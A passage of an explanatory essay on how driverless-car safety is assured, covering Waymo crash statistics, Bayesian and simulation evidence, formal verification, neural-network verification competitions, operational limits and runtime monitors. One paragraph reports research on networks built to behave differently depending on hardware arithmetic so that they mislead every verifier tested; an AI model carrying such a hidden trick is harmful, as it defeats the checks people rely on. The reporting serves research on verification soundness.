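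The choice of benchmark is a bigger problem. Waymo calculates that human drivers around San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27, less than a fifth as high. They used unadjusted police reports from an area that includes Oakland and other cities across the bay. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Adjusting for location makes sense, but a benchmark that can vary this much is a reason not to take any exact percentage too seriously. Waymo still had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than the lower benchmark.

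Teoh and colleagues could not exactly match the driving conditions of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage broken down by speed limit, so they couldn't tell how much of Waymo's safety came from driving on slower streets.

Robotaxis are also often empty, which complicates comparisons of injuries. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at occupied cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit but not evidence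 of good driving. The lack of occupants also can't explain why Waymo's cars have fewer crashes, or why their airbags deploy less often, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

All of this concerns one company. In the IIHS study, 41 crashes involving Cruise, a competitor that took its driverless cars off the road in 2023, met the same standard, but Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive.

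### Eleven weeks on one release

The zero-failure bound assumes that *p* stays the same for every mile, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases. Suppose its cars had driven 250 million miles at half the human death rate, and then 21.3 million on a new release at three times the human rate. The average death rate would still be 30% below the human rate, even though the release now on the road was far more dangerous than human drivers.

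The release that caused the school-bus problem was 11 weeks old when Waymo began installing the fix. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the release could have recorded at most about 22 million miles in that time. At the RAND rate, we would expect 0.24 deaths over that distance. A release five times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of finishing the 11 weeks without a death.

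A larger fleet helps, but not enough. Waymo's published totals for December 2025 and June 2026 imply that its cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the four cities that both totals cover. At that pace, they would drive 39 million miles in eleven weeks, with 0.42 expected deaths.

A single release can provide a useful record of less severe outcomes. In 22 million miles, human drivers would have about 83 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars would have about 15 at their average rate. If a release had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, the company would know well before the 11 weeks were over. The pooling problem therefore mostly affects deaths and other very rare events.

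Waymo defends pooling data across software releases by noting that researchers commonly combine several manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking to estimate the technology's overall effect. That reasoning is fair for judging whether robotaxis have made the streets safer so far. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question, which it answers before deployment with other kinds of evidence.

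### Moving to a new city

Insurers also have to work out what a record in one place means for another, because they must set a price before a fleet arrives. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 crashes from four cities to build a model for this. The rates ranged from 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. (These are higher than the IIHS figures because they include many minor incidents.)

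The model gives more weight to cities that resemble the new city in features such as road layout, pedestrian numbers and past crashes. It treats Boston as similar to San Francisco, for example, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix. Even so, its predictions are extremely uncertain.

| City | Middle estimate, crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
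| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The top of the range for Miami is about 250 times the bottom. The middle estimates also look too optimistic, since all three are well below the rate in every city where Jang had data. But the width of the ranges is believable, because four cities are a very small sample, however many miles the cars have driven in each. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about 12 cities to show reliably that a measure of similarity like this one improves the predictions.

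Local driving fairly quickly narrows the range of plausible rates for common crashes, but not for deaths. At the RAND rate, even a million miles in Miami would produce only about 0.01 expected deaths. For deaths, a company therefore has to argue that the new city is similar enough to the old ones in the ways that affect fatal crashes.

Some conditions are missing from the record. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively little, so the cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes doesn't affect the figures.

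### Faults that disappear into the average

An overall rate can also look excellent while the car has a serious fault in one situation. The school-bus fault, for example, did not add to any of the crash counts because it caused no collisions.

A fault that does cause injuries can be almost as hard to see in the overall crash rate. Waymo's cars have been in roughly one serious crash per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers. Suppose a new fault made them seriously injure one child near a school bus every 100 million miles. Their rate would double to two, but it would still be about 90% lower than the rate for human drivers, compared with 95% before the fault.

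Breaking the figures down by crash type helps a little. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Other drivers may cause most of the rear-end crashes, since in the IIHS study another vehicle hit the Waymo car in 13 of its 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Engineers would still want to know whether the Waymo cars brake in ways that surprise other drivers.

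Splitting crashes into categories leaves fewer in each, so the comparison with human drivers soon becomes uncertain. Teoh and colleagues recorded three crashes with cyclists, which put the rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the statistical range ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. A category for school buses would have even less data, and there may be none for the many hazards that rarely come up in testing.

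### Evidence that comes too late

Waymo accumulated its 271.3 million miles by deploying its cars, so those miles could not have informed the decision to deploy them. Leahy and colleagues describe this problem for autonomous systems generally. If a requirement allows fewer than one accident per million hours, testing it directly means operating an unverified system for a very long time.

Under the zero-failure bound, ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes 3.0/*p* miles without a failure. A car whose rate is exactly *p* would have three failures, on average, over that distance. If the failures are deaths, testing this car over the full distance would be expected to kill three people, whatever the value of *p*. A car with ten times that failure rate would be expected to kill one person in the first thirtieth of the distance, so the company would probably discover the problem early, but only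 after someone had died.

Companies can reduce the danger by testing with a trained driver who takes over when necessary, but the evidence is less direct because they have to work out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. They can also start with a few cars on easy streets and expand as the record improves. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies of this kind, along with regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

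One argument for accepting some of this risk is that human drivers kill people every day, so people also die while we wait for perfect evidence. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But this assumes that the cars are at least slightly safer, which nobody can know from mileage at the time of deployment, so the company needs other grounds for believing it.

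### Combining miles with earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound ignores those other grounds, so a carefully engineered car needs the same 275 million miles as a hastily built one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the miles driven add to the confidence a company already had, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions.

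The researcher's group uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate and update these probabilities as evidence arrives. Engineers can't really justify a complete set of starting probabilities, so in the conservative version they make only one or two statements, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits those statements.

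Suppose engineers have confidence *θ* that the car's rate of fatal crashes is no higher than a goal *g*, and they want to show that it is no higher than *p*, which is a less demanding figure. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, because a safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. A car that misses the goal is only just worse than *p*, because a very dangerous car would soon give itself away. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, Bayes' rule gives

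confidence that the rate is at most *p* = *θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*) × *e*^(−(*p* − *g*)*n*)]

Let *p* be the RAND rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let the goal be ten times lower.

| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in *p* |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save many miles of driving. But a company that is only 50% confident beforehand needs slightly more than the 275 million miles in the simple bound, because the method uses very pessimistic assumptions for everything the company hasn't specified.

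The formula also shows that one release's mileage adds little to engineers' confidence. If they are 90% confident based on what they knew before the release went on the road, 22 million clean miles raise that to just under 92%.

A single fatal crash greatly increases the number of miles needed. In a simpler case where the true rate must be either *g* or *p*, a fatal crash in any given mile is ten times as likely if the rate is *p*, and it would take about 235 million more miles without one to make up for it. A crash counts even more heavily under the conservative method, which then needs an extra assumption about how safe the car could possibly be. Without that assumption, the least favourable possibility is that a car meeting the goal could never crash, so a single crash would prove that this car doesn't meet it.

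The obvious weakness is the starting figure. Engineers who say they are 90% confident may be right much less than 90% of the time, and the calculation would not reveal this. They could check how often their claims about earlier releases were right, but only for outcomes common enough to test. The message's author also mentions later work that allows for changes in the car or in how people use it, and concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

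### Simulated miles

Simulation avoids several of these difficulties. A company can run a new release through millions of simulated miles before anyone rides in it and test every release in the same dangerous situation, and nobody is hurt when the car makes a mistake.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This test is more informative about deaths than a few million ordinary miles, because someone had died in every crash it covered.

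However, these were all crashes that human drivers had. The software may avoid them because it doesn't get drunk or speed, but still cause others that human drivers never would. Reconstructions of human crashes wouldn't include a car that moves forward because its software classifies it as blocking a stopped school bus. The results also depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians react when the car does something that didn't happen in the real crash.

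Simulated miles don't count toward the zero-failure bound the way real ones do. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would put an upper bound of about 0.03 per 100 million miles on the rate of fatal accidents that the simulator can produce, if the simulator gets their frequency right. This bound wouldn't cover accidents the simulator can't produce, and Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model parts of the world they don't know about. A bound on those accidents has to come from real driving, or from an argument that the simulator leaves out very little.

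Companies can check a simulator against common events. If it predicts the right number of minor crashes of each type, that is some reason to trust its predictions of serious ones. But the step from minor to serious crashes needs its own evidence. Among human drivers in Waymo's comparison, about one in 18 injury crashes is serious. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious ones, but there were about three. The ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but software with a different weakness could have few minor crashes and far more serious ones than the ratio predicts.

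## What formal proof establishes, and where it depends on a model of the world

A mathematical proof can cover drives that nobody has made, which test mileage cannot. *Formal verification* uses such proofs, from either theorem proving or model checking, to check a system against its requirements. Engineers start with a precise description of the system, which may be the program itself or a simplified model of it, and write the requirement in logic. If a model checker finds a state that breaks the requirement, it gives the steps that led there, so the engineers know what to fix.

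### Stopping in time

Suppose engineers want to prove that a car travelling at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h) can stop within a certain distance. They assume that it starts braking within 0.5 seconds and then slows down by at least 6 m/s². If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 26.25 metres

This is the worst case, because a lower speed, a quicker reaction or harder braking would each shorten the stopping distance. One calculation therefore covers infinitely many combinations of the three, which no number of test stops could do.

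On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s² and would then need 45 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, because it applies only to cars that brake at 6 m/s² or more. But if there is an obstacle 26.25 metres ahead, this car would hit it at about 38 km/h.

The engineers could assume braking of 3 m/s² from the start, which would make the guarantee true on both wet and dry roads. The car would then have to keep 45 metres clear, or slow to 40 km/h to stop within the original distance. Ice might allow only 1 m/s², and the car would then need 120 metres. Weaker assumptions hold in more places, but they make the car slower and more cautious everywhere. The calculation also assumes that the car detects the obstacle. If the cameras need an extra second to recognise a pedestrian, the car travels another 15 metres.

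If the proof is correct, the car can fail to stop in time only when an assumption is false, so the chance of failure is no higher than the chance of a false assumption. That limit can be quite weak. If the road is too slippery in one emergency stop out of 1,000, the proof by itself can't rule out the car failing that often. But engineers can measure grip on a test track and look up how often it rains, which is much easier than driving far enough to estimate a death rate.

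### Checking every combination of beliefs

Louise Dennis and Fisher apply model checking to the kind of separate decision program that Fisher recommends, which has explicit beliefs and goals. The sensors may produce millions of numbers, but the program receives only a few yes-or-no beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle", so a computer can try every combination of them.

The simplest example has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. The program must try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Whether it does so depends on which rule takes priority.

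| The program believes there is | If the obstacle rule comes first | If the path rule comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither an obstacle nor a path | No action | No action |
| An obstacle | Stops | Stops |
| A path | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| An obstacle and a path | Stops | Follows the path, breaking the requirement |

With the wrong priority, the program passes three of the four cases. Dennis and Fisher's group typically finds mistakes like this one, where each rule is sensible and the program fails only when several things happen at once.

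The fault in Waymo's August 2025 release was similar. A car would stop for a school bus, judge that it was in the way of a priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus was still signalling. If engineers had checked the requirement "never pass a school bus that you believe is signalling", the search would have combined that belief with "I am in the way" and found the fault, however rarely the two occurred together on the road. This kind of check works only if the decision software has explicit beliefs.

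The same check would not have helped in Austin in January 2026, when a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus ahead had no active signals. If the car accepted that answer, it no longer believed the bus was signalling, so driving past would not have broken the requirement.

This kind of model checking proves that a program with certain beliefs will never choose a certain action, but not that those beliefs are true. Leahy and colleagues think it is unclear how anyone could verify that a system's internal picture of its surroundings is correct. A proof about choices can still be valuable when nobody can guarantee the outcome. For example, engineers can't prove that nothing will ever knock a satellite off its path, but they can prove that it will try to return whenever it believes it has drifted. After an accident, such a proof also helps narrow down why the system acted as it did.

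### A cruise control and its driver

Each extra yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, so 20 beliefs give more than a million. The order in which beliefs change can matter too. Engineers therefore often leave out situations they consider impossible, which saves time but adds the assumption that those situations never occur.

Dennis and Fisher's group tried this with a cruise control that can hold four beliefs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The full search considered all 16 combinations of these beliefs after every action, covering 4,906 states in 32 minutes. The group then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. These assumptions cut the search to 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

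Next, they removed a feature that let the software overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. The full search found that the program broke its requirement, but the shorter search still passed it, because that search was based on the assumption that the driver never accelerates at the wrong moment. In a motorway simulation where the driver could do so, a separate monitor detected that the assumption was false.

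The extra 24 minutes were worth it for this program. For a much larger one, the full search might never finish, and engineers would have to decide which kinds of human behaviour to rule out.

### Putting proofs together

Different parts of a real vehicle need different kinds of proof. Dennis and Fisher's group studied platoons, in which vehicles automatically follow a leader driven by a human. With one tool, they proved that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes that the leader has agreed. With another, which handles timing, they proved that the platoon has made a gap for the vehicle by the time it receives the leader's agreement. Together, these results mean that no vehicle joins before there is room.

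The combined argument also assumes that a vehicle has received the leader's agreement whenever it believes it has. A garbled or forged message could make that assumption false, and the vehicle could pull in where there was no gap even though both proofs were correct.

The group also combined proofs about a search-and-rescue rover to show that, when its battery is too low for any available route, it will eventually plan a trip to the charger if there is a way to get there. One part of that argument relies on a general result about how the rover chooses its destination, which the researchers had checked only for particular positions.

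### Catching a piece of a rocket

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) describe verifying the debris-grasping robot from the workshop report when its software was almost complete. The robot takes a three-dimensional picture of a rocket nozzle, chooses where to grip it, and pulls it closer.

The proofs cover requirements for two parts of the software: the one that cleans up the picture and the one that chooses the grip. They apply to a translation of the program into Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker, rather than to the code that runs on the robot. The translation uses simplified versions of the program's library functions, and the proofs treat numbers as exact, whereas computers usually round them.

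One requirement was that the picture must never be empty. To prove it, the researchers changed one of the cleaning steps so that it returns the picture unchanged if it would otherwise delete every point. This satisfies the requirement, but a picture containing only points that should have been deleted may not help the robot choose a good grip.

For eight of the robot's 20 requirements, the researchers wrote monitors that checked the logs of each run. When they weakened the grip to 40 newtons, the nozzle slipped out as the robot pulled, and the monitors detected both the weak grip and the failed pull.

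The monitors also showed that the real robot couldn't meet two requirements it had met in simulation. The gripper was supposed to apply 180 newtons, but that was its maximum and it didn't always reach it, so the team changed the requirement to between 100 and 180. The arm's safety mode also prevented it from pulling the nozzle the required 0.3 metres, so the team lowered the minimum to 0.2. They based the new figures on experiments and similar real cases, which is a sensible way to correct an early guess. But checking the robot against the new figures can't show whether 100 newtons would be enough to hold debris in orbit.

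Another requirement was that the target be motionless before the robot touches it. This was true in every trial because nobody had set the target moving. In orbit, the spacecraft would first have to match the debris's motion, and the researchers acknowledge that it would need some way to tell whether it had succeeded.

### A table leg and an underwater pipe

Another case study in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues used physical trials to improve the model as well as the robot. A robot and a person assemble a table together, and the robot hands over a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. Researchers combined formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements behind the others. Physical trials can expose modelling errors that a proof can't, such as a wrong assumption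 about a person's grip that leads to a dropped table leg. The report lists extending this approach beyond narrow tasks as an open problem.

An underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables is harder to model. It has no satellite positioning, it relies on sonar that shows only part of its surroundings, and engineers can only partly predict how ocean currents will push it around. Researchers verified parts of its control system and the neural networks that interpret its sonar images, but the environment remained the main open problem because of the currents and the incomplete sonar data.

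### What researchers can prove about neural networks

A neural network usually has no short list of beliefs to check, but researchers can still prove properties of its outputs, most often that an output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. Verification tools calculate how high and how low the result of each step could be, then carry those bounds forward to the output.

Simple bounds are often much too wide. Suppose a network makes two copies of a number *x* between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0. But a tool that treats the copies as unrelated will calculate bounds of −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the answer is below 0.2. If it divides the range of *x* into ten equal parts and checks each separately, the bounds shrink to −0.1 and 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

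Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools combine this kind of splitting with bounds that track how quantities are related. Splitting can quickly become impractical. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would give 2^3072 parts.

Proofs are most informative when each input has a clear meaning. One of the competition's standard problems uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can write requirements such as "don't advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching". The competition includes 186 checks of these networks and allows 116 seconds for each,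 though some originally took days.

No one can write a similar requirement for a camera, because no formula defines which pictures contain a pedestrian. Researchers instead take a picture with a known label and try to prove that small changes to it won't alter the network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image classifiers that a researcher trained specially to make such proofs possible. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the proofs allow every value in the picture to change by a fixed amount.

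| Picture set | Largest change to each colour value | Correct on original pictures | Proved correct for every allowed change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly, but training a network to be provable makes it much less accurate. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the narrower one, but the tool could prove less about it, partly because more than twice as many checks exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

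The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The problems for the largest network concern changes to particular pictures, and some involve only a single pixel, so solving them would not prove the network safe. Another set of problems allows the camera to move, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

Even so, one such proof covers more pictures than anyone could test. If each of 3,072 colour values can go up or down by as much as 2, there are up to 5^3072 variations, a number with 2,148 digits. But the colour values in a photograph of the same street taken a second later may differ from the original by much more than 2, and then the proof doesn't apply to it.

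### Whether the proof applies to the network in the car

Computers round their calculations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting 10^16 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found examples that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another.

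Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that change their behavior depending on features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its calculations. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trick by accident, but a company that buys a network from someone else can't rely on a proof that doesn't account for how the company's computers do arithmetic.

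Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2025 competition, under the strictest scoring, the runner-up settled 2,437 problems but gave five answers that were wrong or lacked the required example, while the winner gave none. The competition now includes problems with known answers to catch verifiers that wrongly report a property as proved. Verifiers are becoming easier to build, however. According to Ladner and colleagues, two researchers built the 2026 runner-up in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

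### Writing down what is reasonable

Leahy and colleagues give an example of a requirement in plain language: "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Even this involves recognising a person, deciding to stop and controlling the brakes. Engineers would describe each of these in different terms, and proofs about the three are difficult to connect.

The requirement also needs refining. A car that followed it literally could hardly drive down a street with people on the pavement. Engineers could limit it to people in the road, but then the car could ignore a child running towards the kerb. They could add people about to step into the road, but someone waiting for a bus may look much like someone waiting to cross. They would also need an exception for a police officer waving the car past. Engineers could state each version precisely enough to prove that a car meets it, but that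 car could still drive badly.

Besides setting rules about what a car must never do, engineers have to require that it eventually gets somewhere, because a parked car would satisfy nearly all of those rules. At a busy crossing, they can prove that it will get through only by assuming that pedestrians will eventually leave a gap. If no gap appears, a human driver might edge forward until someone lets the car through. That is often reasonable, but it is hard to specify exactly how far and how fast a car may edge towards people.

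Social expectations are even harder to define. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues cites the requirement to "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as one that researchers struggle to define. Fisher and colleagues exclude the question of what makes a decision good from their work on certification, partly because cultures differ on it.

### Proof and testing

Critics of formal proof can argue that it solves the easier part of the problem. Once engineers have described the road, the people on it and what a self-driving car ought to do, a computer can check whether the car will do it, but most of the danger may come from what the engineers left out of the description.

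Supporters of formal proof can reply that testing needs requirements too. A simulator can run a million encounters with pedestrians, but someone has to define which ones the car handled well. Writing the assumptions down also exposes them to criticism. Anyone who reads "the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more" can ask whether that holds in rain, whereas a record of a million safe miles might not show that the roads were always dry. Proving that a system meets an incomplete set of requirements can still rule out some disasters.

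The critics have a good answer to the first point. People can often recognise bad driving without being able to define it. A passenger will notice if a car frightens a cyclist, even if no requirement covers cyclists. Real roads also contain things that nobody thought to put in a model, such as kangaroos, so a test drive can reveal a new kind of problem. A proof can reveal unexpected consequences of its model, but not problems caused by things the model leaves out.

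The safety benefit of formal proof depends on why cars fail. In San Antonio, a Waymo car detected water that might be too deep and kept going. Checking the requirement "never enter water that you believe may be too deep" could have caught that before anyone drove the car. Volvo's software misjudged the distance to a hopping kangaroo, so proving that it always braked for animals it believed were close would not have helped. By Waymo's account, its first closed-lane incidents on Bay Area freeways involved mistaken beliefs, bad choices or both. A company could sort its own incidents the same way. The share in which the car's beliefs were correct but it chose the wrong action would be a rough estimate of the share that a proof about its decisions might have prevented.

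## Limiting where the system works, monitoring it, and arguing from incomplete evidence

Tests and proofs apply only in certain conditions, so engineers can rely on them by keeping the system in those conditions. They can also add monitors that detect when the conditions no longer hold, and give the system something safe to do then. These measures will still miss some hazards, so engineers have to state in the safety case that its list of hazards is incomplete and explain why the system is acceptably safe anyway.

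### Limits that a machine can check

A human driver can follow an instruction such as "don't drive in bad weather", but a driverless car needs limits it can measure. The draft United Nations rules on automated driving had manufacturers describe a car's operational design domain (ODD) by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

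Limits on location are the easiest to enforce. A car can look up its position on a map, and its route planner can reject any trip that leaves the permitted streets. Limits on rain and fog are harder to enforce because they can set in during a trip, and the car may not have an instrument that measures them properly.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* gives the example of a car that is allowed to drive only in rain up to a certain intensity. Its rain sensor is part of the automatic windscreen wipers, so the designers treat the switch to fast wiping as the limit. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain becomes too heavy for the car.

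Designers also leave a margin for slow or inaccurate sensors. In another of the York examples, a drone can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20, but its software allows it to fly only in winds below 12. The margin simplifies the check but reduces flying time. Suppose winds at a site average 10 km/h and follow the Rayleigh distribution, a common model of wind speeds. The wind would be below 15 km/h 83% of the time and below 12 km/h 68% of the time, so the margin would reduce flying hours by nearly a fifth.

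The limits needn't form a single range. A program that looks for tumours in medical images might be suitable only for patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because its training data covered only those ages. A clinic that knew only the youngest and oldest permitted ages would wrongly use the program on patients aged 46 to 64.

### Recognising the boundary

A system can leave its ODD without doing anything unusual. SACE describes a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. If the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear point at which to stop. A car designed for motorways can leave its ODD when an accident diverts traffic onto a minor road.

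The guidance distinguishes four states, according to whether the system is inside its limits and whether it is operating autonomously.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **System in control** | Normal operation | Higher risk: the system should return, hand over control or carry out its fallback |
| **Person in control** | Safe if the handover worked | Safe if the handover worked, but the system must not switch itself back on |

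Handing control to a person is often too slow. The York guidance cites evidence that a driver can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. Operators who rarely take over also lose practice, and a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive it.

A system can also give up control too early. An autonomous ship that does so in a wide channel, where it could have carried on safely, may surprise a crew that isn't ready. If the channel keeps widening and narrowing, the ship may repeatedly hand over control and take it back. Engineers can reduce this by using different thresholds for stopping and restarting. For example, a drone might land when the wind reaches 12 km/h and take off again only after the wind has stayed below 9 km/h for ten minutes. The ship could also avoid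 the problem by choosing a route with wider channels.

Tests of whether the system recognises its boundary therefore have to cover approaching the limit, crossing it and coming back, including cases where the system recognises each change too early, too late or not at all. When several conditions together define the limit, tests can only cover a sample of the possible combinations, so the guidance also recommends simulation and analysis.

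### What the limits cost

Restricting the ODD works best when a small part of the driving causes a large part of the danger. Suppose a car has 10 hazardous events per million miles. Heavy rain accounts for 5% of the miles and four of the events, while dry nights account for 30% of the miles and two of the events.

If the company stops driving in heavy rain, it removes much of the danger and loses little service. Six events remain over 950,000 miles, or 6.3 per million. If it also stops driving at night, four events remain over 650,000 miles, or 6.2 per million, so it loses almost a third of the remaining service with hardly any effect on the rate.

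In this example, the car has 80 hazardous events per million miles in heavy rain. If human drivers have 100 in the same rain, keeping the car off the road improves the company's record but makes passengers who ride with a human driver instead slightly less safe. The company will probably have driven few miles in heavy rain, though, so it can't be as sure of the 80 as it is of its overall rate. A sensible policy might be to start with a narrow ODD and expand it as evidence comes in, even though some early restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

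Narrowing the ODD is also useful as a temporary measure, as when Waymo restricted its cars during the 2026 recalls.

### A simple controller that takes over

The software that drives a car well is usually too complicated to verify completely. In the *Simplex architecture*, engineers instead verify a much simpler controller that takes over when necessary. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The system has three main parts:

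- a complex controller, often based on machine learning, that normally operates the system
- a runtime monitor that checks whether a stated safety condition still holds
- a simple, verified controller that takes over when the monitor detects a problem

The monitor has to switch controllers while the simple one can still succeed. The earlier car travels at up to 15 metres per second and needs at most 26.25 metres to stop. If its monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car covers up to 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch whenever it detects less than 27.75 metres of clear road ahead. If it waited for the distance to fall below 26.25 metres, the simple controller might take over too late.

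Engineers can then prove that the car will stop before a stationary obstacle whatever the complex controller does, without proving anything about how a neural network chooses its route. They can also retrain the network without redoing the proof, as long as they don't change the monitor, the simple controller or anything those two depend on.

The proof still assumes that the car brakes as hard as expected and that the monitor can detect the obstacle. If both controllers rely on the same camera, low sun may cause both to miss the obstacle. A separate laser sensor would help, though heavy rain or dirt could affect both the camera and the laser.

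A simple controller is also much easier to design for some systems than for others. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that stops for an obstacle may be hit by the lorry behind it. If the simple controller has to account for traffic in every direction, it starts to become another complex driving program.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can also use a monitor to check that the conditions of an earlier proof still hold. If a proof assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s², the monitor can compare this with the car's measured deceleration when it brakes hard. But most braking is gentle, and slowing at 2 m/s² for a red light doesn't show that the car could brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency. The monitor therefore has to use indirect signs such as temperature or slipping wheels, much as the car in the York example uses its wipers.

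Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers write down the assumptions of each learned component, such as the quality of its sensor data and how quickly it must respond. A component that detects pedestrians would then output the label "pedestrian" along with its evidence, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions in which the result is likely to be reliable. When those conditions don't hold, it would output "unknown" instead of an unreliable label that the rest of the software would use as if it were correct.

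Even a monitor that works perfectly may not show why a system is behaving unexpectedly. Leahy and colleagues distinguish between a system that has left its operating conditions and one whose designers described those conditions wrongly. If a car slows down less than expected, it may be on ice, which its ODD excludes. Or it may be on an ordinary wet road where the engineers assumed too much grip, in which case every car in the fleet has been following too closely in the rain. Leahy and colleagues think existing monitoring methods aren't designed to tell these situations apart.

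### A hundred false alarms for each real one

A monitor for rare conditions can produce mostly false alarms even when it is very accurate. If one decision in 100,000 falls outside the operational design domain (ODD), a monitor that detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one.

In 10 million decisions, 100 will be outside the ODD, and the monitor will detect 99 of them. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the car stops at every alarm, it will make about 100 unnecessary stops for each necessary one. At one decision per second, there will be a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a decision outside the ODD about every 28 hours.

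The proportion depends on how rare the problem is.

| Decisions outside the ODD | Real alarms per 10 million decisions | False alarms per 10 million decisions | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |

If a company gets better at keeping its cars inside the ODD, a smaller share of its alarms will therefore be real, even if the monitor hasn't got worse. Reviewers may then start to ignore the alarms, and engineers may feel pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

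Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms. If it detected 90% of real cases and raised false alarms on 0.01% of the rest, there would be 11 false alarms for each true one, but it would miss ten real cases out of 100 instead of one.

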